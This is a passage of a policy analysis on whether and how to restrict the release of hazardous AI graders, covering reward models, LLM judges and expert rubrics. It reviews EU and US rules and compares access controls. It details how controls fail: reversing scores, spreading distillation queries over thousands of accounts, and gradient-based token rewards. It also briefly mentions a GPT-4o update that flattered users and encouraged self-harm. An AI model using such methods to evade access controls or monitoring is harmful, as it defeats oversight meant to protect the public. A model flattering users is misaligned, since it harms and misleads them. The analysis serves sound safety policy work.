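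The greater risk is that developers would avoid review by building less useful safety tools. A non-profit might leave biological weapons out of its safety classifier so that nobody could call it hazardous. Small companies that used the classifier would then have no protection against some of the most dangerous requests.

GAO's 2023 report describes how HHS officials hesitated to add the COVID-19 virus to the list of select agents because hospitals and testing laboratories would have faced extra reporting and inspections during the pandemic. The law let officials waive those requirements for at most 60 days. Restricting a grader already in wide use could similarly disrupt the companies that rely on it for protection, while people who had downloaded it for harmful purposes would keep their copies.

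### Failures that copying makes worse

The table separates the faults in the rules from the faults in how people applied them. The last column is a judgement about graders.

| Failure | Fault in the design | Fault in the execution | Could a grader regime correct it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referrals | Reviewers saw only what agencies sent, under an undefined standard | HHS left GAO's recommendation open for nearly three years | No, once the weights are public |
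| Late review | National reviewers first saw the H5N1 work at publication | The board had no practical way to share details privately | No, if the review follows the release |
| Gaps in coverage | The rules depended on federal money, a short list and narrow definitions | Boston University and its funder disagreed about what to report | No, once an uncovered developer publishes |
| Secrecy | P3CO did not require HHS to explain its decisions publicly | HHS shared less than it safely could | Mostly, by publishing the reasons later |
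| Instability | A president could replace the policies at will | The replacement was more than ten months late | Only for graders that developers held back |
| Overreach | Broad wording covered low-risk work | Suspended projects had no route to a review | Yes, by releasing the grader, but the lost time is gone |

For most of these failures, a fault in the policy's design is worse than a mistake in carrying it out, because a design fault affects every similar case and people can plan around it. But graders can be copied, so occasional mistakes in carrying out the policy are much more serious for them than in a laboratory.

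If each experiment carries a similar small chance of an accident, oversight that stops 90% of these experiments removes about 90% of the accident risk. Graders that provide the same dangerous capability are different because someone who wants to misuse it needs only one of them. Suppose five developers each want to publish such a grader, and reviewers have a 10% chance of missing each one. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one grader is published is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 developers, it is 88%. A published laboratory method can be copied just as freely, but oversight of pathogens also prevents accidents, so it can be worth having even when it misses some cases.

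A gap in coverage is worse than a 10% error rate in reviews. If one of the five developers is outside the rules and publishes its grader, perfect reviews of the other four achieve almost nothing. Gaps in coverage are therefore the most damaging design failure in release controls for graders, along with any rule that starts the review after release.

Slow decisions do less permanent damage if developers have to wait for them, because a developer can still publish a withheld grader later. If the rules let developers publish whenever reviewers miss a deadline, a late review could do as much harm as no review. A better rule would extend the restriction for a short, fixed period and require the reviewers to explain the delay. An indefinite hold would repeat what happened to the tuberculosis projects.

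When a single developer has a particular hazardous grader, a 10% error rate in review means only a 10% chance of a mistaken release, and the review may prevent the capability from spreading at all. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with graders that have no close substitute.

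## Which existing AI rules reach a grader

Existing AI rules in the European Union and the United States mostly don't cover hazardous graders, because nearly all of those rules apply to models that are very general, very large or both. If the rules did cover these graders, a separate review would be unnecessary.

Three test cases help show the limits of these rules: an 8-billion-parameter reward model that returns only a number, like the largest in the Skywork series; a general language model prompted to act as a judge; and a rubric for marking answers about hazardous biology, with answers that specialists have labelled. The legal definitions quoted below don't mention graders, so how they apply to these cases has to be inferred from their wording.

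### Generality in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" AI models, defined as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines use a rough test of whether training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

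Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a consistent example, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model crosses the threshold after about 2.1 trillion tokens, and developers now train models of that size on several times that many. The small reward model would therefore probably meet the compute test, if the count includes the pretraining of the language model it was built from. It would not meet the generation test, because it only produces a number.

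Some reward models write an assessment before giving a score, so they could pass both parts. They might still be exempt, because the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if they meet the compute test. PPC Land quotes the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky calling this exclusion probably the most important part of the document. Grading could be seen as narrow or broad, since a good reward model can score poems, code and medical advice but does nothing else with them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines never define "significant generality" and that a model below the compute threshold may also qualify.

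The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to one used as a judge, and its provider has the same duties whether or not customers use it to grade virology answers. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. In that case they must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The rubric and its labels aren't a model, so these rules don't restrict their publication.

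### Three state laws with one threshold

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the three laws' threshold definitions "materially identical", so the Illinois wording is a good guide to the other two.

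The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

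The small reward model is far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With 8 billion parameters, it would need about 2,100 trillion training tokens to reach it. A large company's internal reward model is a harder case because the company may have made it by further training one of its own frontier models. The Illinois law counts the original training too, so the reward model's total could exceed the threshold. The law probably still wouldn't cover it, since nobody designed it for generality of output.

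Existing rules cover a general model used as a judge if it is a frontier model, but they place the duties on its developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers under New York's law if they only use, host or build on other developers' models. Someone who combines a hazardous rubric with a rented model therefore has no duties under that law.

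The Illinois act requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased "model weights", but it defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model". A reward model's parameters influence a frontier model during training but don't become part of it, so a company could apparently omit its reward models, rubrics and labels from that description. The reporting clause on stolen weights also wouldn't cover the theft of a grader, because it applies only to frontier models and only to thefts that lead to death or injury.

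The act's definition of catastrophic risk contains a clause that would be useful in a rule for graders. It excludes information that a model gives out if the public can already get something very similar "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a marginal risk test with a fixed baseline, so a developer can't excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's, which critics of marginal risk object to.

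Legislators knew that their thresholds left out smaller models. The RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained using a larger model or its output to have similar capabilities, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million (A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). A small grader trained on a frontier model's scores is loosely a distilled model, but it lacks the larger model's other abilities and would rarely cost that much. The final act dropped the clause (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). California's legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need another law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

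### Developers' own frameworks

Large developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which seem to have the same gap. OpenAI designed its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework to align with the three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring, and a framework can comply with those laws without mentioning graders.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focus their security goals mainly on preventing the theft of model weights, with stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. A reward model that can't write a laboratory protocol would probably rank low on such a scale, even if it could identify very accurately which protocols work.

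Companies have commercial reasons to guard their graders anyway. Anthropic, for example, keeps its training environments private. But a company can give up a trade secret whenever publishing becomes more profitable, while a safety commitment is supposed to be harder to abandon.

### Export controls, in force and otherwise

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*). It exempted all open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*). The small reward model would be too small for the rule to cover, and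 publishing its weights would also exempt it as an open model.

In May 2025 Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department formally replaced it, though many accounts have called it rescinded since the announcement. In May 2026 GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule because it was still legally in effect. Commerce sent a replacement for parts of the rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

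A different kind of export control could reach a grader of any size. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and later withdrew all the controls (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

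The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither has a compute threshold. Mayer Brown warns in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the same reasoning could extend to other companies' cloud products, particularly cybersecurity tools that attackers could repurpose. A large set of verifiers for unpatched software would be an obvious candidate for such controls.

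A court might not uphold such a letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce stretched its authority, because someone who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights or code. Past rules treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. But the essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. The government would therefore have a stronger case against a developer who planned to hand over a grader's weights than it had against Anthropic, which was only selling access.

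It would need to act early, though. The export regulations exclude software that is already widely disseminated, so a letter sent after the weights were on Hugging Face would probably have no legal force or practical effect.

Export law might also cover the rubric, although every AI-specific rule misses it. Export law controls "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers from an AI model might qualify. Expert instructions for judging whether hazardous laboratory work will succeed seem to fit the definition better than most chatbot answers do, provided that the work concerns a controlled pathogen. No one appears to have tested this argument, and publishing the rubric would again exempt it.

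Company-specific letters are a poor basis for a lasting system because they are confidential, they arrive without warning, and other developers can't learn from them where the limits are. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knows which technical parameters matter, it could instead publish a control in a temporary category for newly identified technologies. That control could apply to graders based on what they do, regardless of size.

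### The 2026 federal review

The newest federal process relies on tests of what models can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, calls for classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

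Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials told companies they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

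On this account, the review would no longer cover the small reward model as soon as its developer chose to publish the weights, which is the decision a release control governs. A closed reward model would probably not be covered either. It can't carry out a cyberattack, so a benchmark that measures attacks would miss its ability to recognise good ones. A leading closed model used as a judge would be covered for its general abilities, but the rubric would not be.

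*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the exclusion short-sighted. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during testing. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from testing for that reason. MacCarthy also rejects the common argument that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards within minutes, since people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation.

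That dispute matters less for graders, because accurate scores make a hazardous grader dangerous whether or not it has safeguards that users could remove.

### Dual-use foundation models and NTIA's advice

Much of the American approach goes back to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, contains "at least tens of billions of parameters" and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The modification clause resembles the "minor modification" test in DURC policy, and a reversed or retrained grader might meet it. The size requirement would have excluded every model in the Skywork series regardless.

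The order also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. This was a rare attempt to treat a specialised model more strictly than a general one of the same size. The lower threshold would have covered a large model that scores viral genomes, but not a language model that marks written answers about virology.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been drafting voluntary guidance to go with it, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second, apparently the last, in January 2025, days before the revocation. The guidance covered the same category of model as the order, so it would have been little help to the developer of a small grader.

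The 2023 order also led to NTIA's July 2024 report on open weights, which advised against immediate restrictions. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the ability to act later, because the evidence on marginal risk didn't yet justify restrictions or rule them out. Restrictions would slow research on safety and bias and make models harder to inspect. They might also move investment to countries with looser rules, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code.

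NTIA also gave an example of a harm that a size-based rule would have missed. People were already making fake sexual images, including images of children, with open models far smaller than the order's definition required. One family of image generators that NTIA cites ranges from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters.

Monitoring also has drawbacks. NTIA acknowledged that it would be expensive, that it could burden small companies, and that harm might occur while officials were still gathering evidence. Nobody seems to have begun monitoring graders.

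### Why size thresholds miss small graders

The table gives the likely result for each test case. The entries are all inferences from the definitions, and "possibly" marks those that depend on an untested legal argument.

| Rule | Small reward model | General model as judge | Rubric and labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably not. It doesn't generate text. | Yes | No |
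| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | Only if it is a frontier model | No |
| 2025 export rule, unenforced | No | Only if closed and above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Company-specific export letter | Possibly, before publication | Possibly | Possibly, before publication |
| 2026 federal review, voluntary | No, if the weights are open | Only if closed and highly capable | No |
| 2023 executive order, revoked | No | Only if large and capable of serious harm | No |

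Compute is a reasonable measure of how capable a general model is likely to be, but it is almost no guide to what a grader has learned to recognise. Suppose a developer takes an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and trains it on 1,000 pairs of answers that virologists have compared. At 500 tokens per answer, the pairs add a million tokens, or about one fifteen-millionth of the compute total. A thousand comparisons of polite and rude emails of the same length would add just as much. No compute threshold could separate the two graders, even though the virologists' judgement makes the first far more hazardous.

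Generality is also a poor test for hazardous graders, because legislators use it to identify models that could do harm in many ways, and such a grader may be useful for only one task.

There is still a good case for leaving graders out of these laws. A compute threshold is easy to apply, and developers can work out before training whether they will cross it. Lowering it to 10²³ operations would cover a vast number of fine-tuned models, nearly all harmless, and still wouldn't cover any rubrics. Illinois's annual audits would make no sense for a non-profit with a spam classifier. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, presumably to avoid such burdens.

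Most of the harm from a grader also comes through the model it trains. If a large company used one to train a dangerous frontier model, the state laws would already apply to that model. These laws offer less protection against a criminal who uses a grader to train a smaller model, and who would ignore a reporting law anyway. In that case, only a limit on the grader's release could help, and only if no good substitute were available.

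The omission is therefore right for general reward models and broad safety classifiers, which add little risk. It is harder to defend for expert rubrics in hazardous subjects and for large collections of cyberattack verifiers. Legislators could cover those with a short rule about what a grader can distinguish, without changing the compute thresholds.

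## Ways to restrict access to a grader, and how each can fail

Existing laws don't restrict most hazardous graders, so developers usually decide who may have them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a scale that Solaiman drew up for generative models, running from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to fully open. The table adapts this scale to graders, starting with the lightest restriction.

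| Option | Who decides | What the developer holds back | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The developer | Nothing | Permission for some uses |
| Staged release | The developer, or a regulator that requires it | The weights, for a time | Time |
| A test without its answer key or rubric | The test's makers | The key, rubric and labels | The ability to mark answers themselves and find mistakes in the key |
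| A scoring service | The host, who approves users and sets limits | The weights, rubric and labels | Privacy, a fixed version and the freedom to adapt the grader |
| Evaluators and governments only | The developer, perhaps by agreement with a government | Everything, from everyone else | All access, for most academics and small developers |
| No release | The developer | Everything | All use and all outside checking |

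### Licences and staged release

A licence can forbid harmful uses of a grader, but it can't stop people who have the weights from ignoring it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break the platforms' content policies.

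Licence breaches are harder to detect with a grader because it never appears in the finished product. If someone reverses a reward model and trains a language model with it, the reward model's developer sees at most a badly behaved language model, with no sign of which grader trained it. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help enforce ordinary licences, but a model trained on a grader's scores doesn't inherit the grader's weights. Licence terms therefore mainly restrain companies that have a reputation to protect or fear being sued. NTIA mentions that an agency could review licences before developers release weights, but this would improve the wording of licences more than their enforcement.

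In a staged release, a small group gets the grader first, and the developer watches what happens before widening access. This works fairly well for a chatbot, since early users' requests reveal what people try to do with it. Early use of a grader reveals less, because any harm appears in a model that someone trains elsewhere. A patient misuser can also wait for the last stage, when the weights become public. The delay is still useful if outside specialists spend it checking whether the grader ranks hazardous answers correctly.

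Casper and colleagues also discuss technical arrangements that could serve as intermediate stages. One is to encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has approved, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the smallest Skywork reward model has 600 million. Another is to keep part of the model on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, which is a problem for reward models because the obvious part to withhold is the small final layer that produces the score.

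### A test without its answer key

The makers of a hazardous test can publish the questions, keep the answer key secret and mark other people's answers themselves. But anyone with enough expertise, or a good enough model, can write a replacement key. Secrecy also prevents honest researchers from checking the original key for mistakes.

The makers reveal less if they return only a total score than if they return a mark for each answer. For a test of 1,000 questions, a total carries at most about 10 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), while separate marks carry up to 1,000 bits. A total is enough to compare two models, but it doesn't show a developer which answers the grader marked down.

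Reporting just the total score protects the answer key only if the makers also limit submissions. Otherwise, someone could change one answer, resubmit the test, and tell from the new total whether the change was an improvement. Even a few totals help a little, since a misuser with 20 versions of a model could submit answers from each and keep the most dangerous one.

### Why a scoring service doesn't remove the danger

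*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers offer controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system instead of distributing it. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from bypassing those restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it.

Keeping a chatbot's weights on a server can remove much of the danger, because the harmful product is an answer, such as instructions for a weapon, and the developer can refuse to provide it. With a grader, the score itself steers training. Hosting the grader stops users from altering its weights, but they can reverse the sign of every returned score on their own computers, where the host can't see it. With an expert grader or an attack verifier, they can misuse the scores without reversing them. The host also can't refuse to score hazardous answers, because safety testers need those scores.

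The large Chinese AI company DeepSeek has apparently used a commercial service in this way, though not to train a model for harm. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek sent Claude more than 150,000 requests through accounts that broke Anthropic's rules. In some of them, it asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic sells Claude as a general-purpose model, so DeepSeek did not have to steal its weights to use it as a grader.

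### What query limits can and can't catch

The best argument for a scoring service is that training needs far more scores than testing. Take a modest training run of 500 steps, in which the model answers 64 prompts at each step and gives 8 answers to each prompt:

500 × 64 × 8 = 256,000 scores

An evaluation with 1,000 items needs 1,000 scores, so a limit of 5,000 scores a month would not restrict it. Under the same limit, the training run would take more than four years on one account. Price would be a much weaker barrier, because the entire run would cost between $5 and $7 at the rates Lee and colleagues paid for Jev's scores.

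But volume says little about purpose, as some simple cases show:

| Activity | Scores needed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one model on 1,000 items | 1,000 | Legitimate |
| Picking the best of 100 attempts at each of 10 hazardous tasks | 1,000 | Misuse |
| Testing 256 saved versions of a model on 1,000 items each | 256,000 | Legitimate |
| Training a model to avoid hazardous answers | 256,000 | Legitimate |
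| Training a model to give hazardous answers | 256,000 | Misuse |

A volume limit can separate the first activity from the last but not from the second, which may be all that a misuser with an expert grader needs. It also can't separate the two training runs, which differ only in what the user does with the scores.

A host that also reads the answers can learn more. Training produces groups of answers to the same prompt, and the average score moves steadily over hundreds of steps. If answers to questions about weapons keep getting more useful, someone may be training a model for harm or for safety research. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) describes how OpenAI deliberately trained its gpt-oss model to perform malicious tasks before release, to find out how dangerous it could become. Such a test would look much like an attack to a scoring service.

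Limits per account also fail if one user controls many accounts. Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Split across 20,000 accounts, the 256,000 scores come to about 13 each, which is below any sensible limit. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, collecting the scores for the whole training run would take about two hours. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators moved their traffic to another.

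Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but US security agencies make similar ones. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and resellers so that no single provider sees the full pattern. These reports all concern distillation, which can also be used on a grader. A user can train a copy on the scores the grader returns, and no limit or later ban affects the copy.

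### Vetting users and altering scores

Vetting seems more promising than counting. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which isn't open to the general public, although attackers had repeatedly targeted the models that anyone could buy. This is weak evidence, since a successful attempt might go unnoticed. But a hazardous grader could have even fewer users, and a host with 30 approved laboratories can call each one about an unusual week of use, which a company with millions of customers can't do.

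However, the person using an account may not be the one the host approved. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the work, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. But the findings could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

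Monitoring has improved since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers could collect by around 90 to 99%. If similar methods worked as well for a scoring service, the misuser in the example would get between 2,560 and 25,600 scores instead of 256,000, enough for 5 to 50 steps at 512 scores a step. Five steps would probably be too few for the run to succeed, but 50 is as many as the *Autorubric* experiment used to get its modest gain. 25,600 scores would also be plenty for picking out the best answers to a few hazardous questions.

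NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the responses to users whom a company suspects. This makes a chatbot's answer slightly less useful, but it makes a grader's score wrong, and a tester whom the host has wrongly suspected might declare a dangerous model safe. Anthropic had already faced a milder version of this problem. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it apologised for applying invisible safeguards to Claude Fable 5 and called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". Invisible safeguards had been quicker to build because users can't easily probe what they can't see. A scoring service for safety tests should refuse suspicious requests openly, even though this helps attackers learn where the limits are.

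Returning only average scores would be a stronger protection. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which of, say, eight answers to a prompt was best, but someone comparing two models may need only one average for each. The host could return the average for a batch of 1,000 answers and reject batches that largely repeat earlier ones. Testers would then not see the individual failures they want to fix, so the host might reserve separate scores for the users it trusts most.

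### What the weights give beyond scores

A user with the weights has no query limit, leaves no record with the developer and can retrain the grader. According to work published in 2026, the user can also estimate which words in an answer contributed to its score. This helps in training, because an ordinary score applies to the whole answer and so gives every word in a good answer the same credit, including the useless ones.

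Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, did this with an LLM judge that decides whether an answer meets each item in a rubric. Inside the judge, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each token. The researchers calculated the gradient for each token, meaning how much the log probability of the judge's verdict would change if those numbers changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding and adding up the results gives an estimate, b, of the token's contribution to the verdict. They then divided the reward between the tokens:

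token's reward = answer's reward × exp(b/τ) / (sum of exp(b/τ) over all tokens)

The number τ sets how strongly the reward concentrates on the most important tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with contributions of 2, 1 and 0, and earns a reward of 1. With τ at 1, the tokens receive 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whereas ordinary training would treat all three alike.

On two medical tests, ordinary training took 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps as this method to reach the same results. With the same speed-up, the 500-step run in the earlier example would take roughly 260 to 290 steps. The method also improved final results. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.2 on HealthBench before training, 39.5 after ordinary training and 44.5 after training with token-level rewards.

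The judge in that experiment was a frozen copy of the small model. Replacing it with a judge of 30 billion parameters raised the HealthBench score only to 45.9. Much of the useful knowledge presumably came from the physicians' rubrics, which even a weak judge could apply. A developer who guards a judge's weights but publishes an expert rubric may therefore be protecting the less valuable part. The result might not hold for subjects the small model doesn't understand well enough to apply the rubric.

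*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to two downloadable Skywork reward models. For each token, the method compares the change that would raise the reward model's score with the change that training is about to make. Tokens for which the two agree get a larger share of the update, while the average share stays the same. This produced better average results than training on scores alone in all four settings tested, with models from the Qwen and Llama families. The method works only if the grader and the trained model split text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of grader.

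Such estimates can be wrong about individual tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) therefore starts each token at the ordinary reward for its solution step and uses the gradients only to adjust that baseline.

All three papers trained models to be more helpful or to reason better, and none tested a reversed grader or a hazardous subject. The methods should still work in those cases, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the grader measures. A scoring service would keep a misuser from using these methods, but the gain from token-level rewards is moderate. Someone who wants to cause harm would probably value privacy and unlimited use of the grader more.

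### Sharing with evaluators and governments, or with nobody

If a scoring service reveals too much, the developer can share the grader with only a few testing organisations and government bodies. Those recipients may need the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls audits with full access one of the most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, because testers who see only outputs can't measure what someone could do by modifying the model. The same reasoning applies to a grader that could become hazardous with a little retraining.

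Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology. Its classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish researchers redesigning toxins for medicines from those doing so for weapons, and it now argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. This argument is about models that help with research, but an expert biology grader raises the same problem, because the host can't infer users' intentions from the answers they submit.

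A developer who chooses the recipients can leave out critics and competitors. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead and sort users by purpose, such as learning or advanced research. That would be fairer to outsiders, but a regulator would need staff who understand each hazardous subject. Government access is also risky because an agency could use a large set of attack verifiers to prepare attacks as well as to stop them.

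Each extra copy of the weights also makes a leak more likely. Suppose 20 organisations hold the weights and each has a 2% chance of leaking them each year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If they instead send answers to one secure host for grading, attackers have only one place to steal the weights from, though they can still steal the organisations' accounts.

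The strictest option is not to release the grader at all. The UK AI Security Institute says that withholding the weights of a high-risk system can be a strong defence. But outsiders then can't reproduce the developer's results. If a company announces that its new model passed a safety test that used a secret grader, the public has to trust both the model's developer and the grader's, which are often the same company. Secrecy also fails if someone steals the grader or builds an equivalent one.

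### Copies and releases in other countries

A company can reverse most mistakes with a model it offers as a service. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

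The UK AI Security Institute points out that taking down the official files can still slow their spread. It also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that people stop using the old one. That would work for small companies that use a safety classifier honestly, but someone misusing a grader has no reason to switch to a safer one.

The files are also easy to move. An 8-billion-parameter grader stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can download in just over 20 minutes. Companies can watch for unusually large transfers leaving their networks, but that won't stop someone from photographing an expert rubric, which might be only a few pages long. As with the H5N1 papers, restricting material after others have seen it may achieve very little.

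One country's restrictions also cannot prevent an equivalent release elsewhere. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable safety tests.

A restriction might still delay access to a comparable grader. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. For a grader that depends mostly on a model's general ability, the delay might be about the same. It could be longer for one that depends on virologists' labels, since a foreign developer would have to recruit its own virologists, and shorter if someone leaks or copies the original. Whether a year's delay justifies the restriction depends on what defenders do in that time. Verifiers for unpatched software may be harmless by then if vendors have fixed the flaws, but an answer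 key for laboratory work doesn't become obsolete in the same way.

### Three positions on control

The public debate has been about open models in general, and few of the people named have said anything about graders. The three positions below therefore mostly extend arguments about open models to graders.

The first position is to *control no graders*. The software company Databricks told NTIA that the biggest risks it saw would come from prohibiting wide availability of model weights. The research group EleutherAI argued that open weights let many more people work on safety than the few employed at industry laboratories. The free-speech argument for publishing weights also supports this position, although Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general free-speech right to publish them.

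These arguments are stronger for graders than for the models they were first made about. Most graders have free substitutes, and many exist to make other models safer. Every practical restriction can also be evaded. Criminals can ignore licences, attackers can get around query limits by using many accounts, and foreign developers can ignore all these restrictions. Someone who holds this position would put the effort into securing DNA synthesis and patching software, which protects against attackers whichever grader they have.

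A policy of openness has a problem with the first grader of its kind. Before an answer key written by specialists is released, it has no free substitute, yet the policy gives nobody a reason to stop and consider whether to release it.

The second position is to *control only scarce expert graders and attack verifiers*. Petropoulos and colleagues support a similar approach for open models. They want stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises work by Seger and colleagues, who recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged and gated access. NTIA didn't recommend restrictions, but accepted that targeted ones might be less burdensome than broad ones.

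For graders, the main attraction is that only a few would need to be restricted. A host with a handful of graders to protect can vet 30 laboratories properly, and developers of ordinary reward models would notice no change. The restrictions would also cover the graders that are dangerous without any reversal, which are the most useful to someone who wants to misuse them.

But someone has to identify those graders before release, and the developer may not recognise one. They also become less scarce as open models improve, so a restriction that made sense at first could be pointless within a year. A scoring service is also a weaker safeguard for expert graders than for other kinds, because a misuser may need only a few hundred scores to pick out a working answer.

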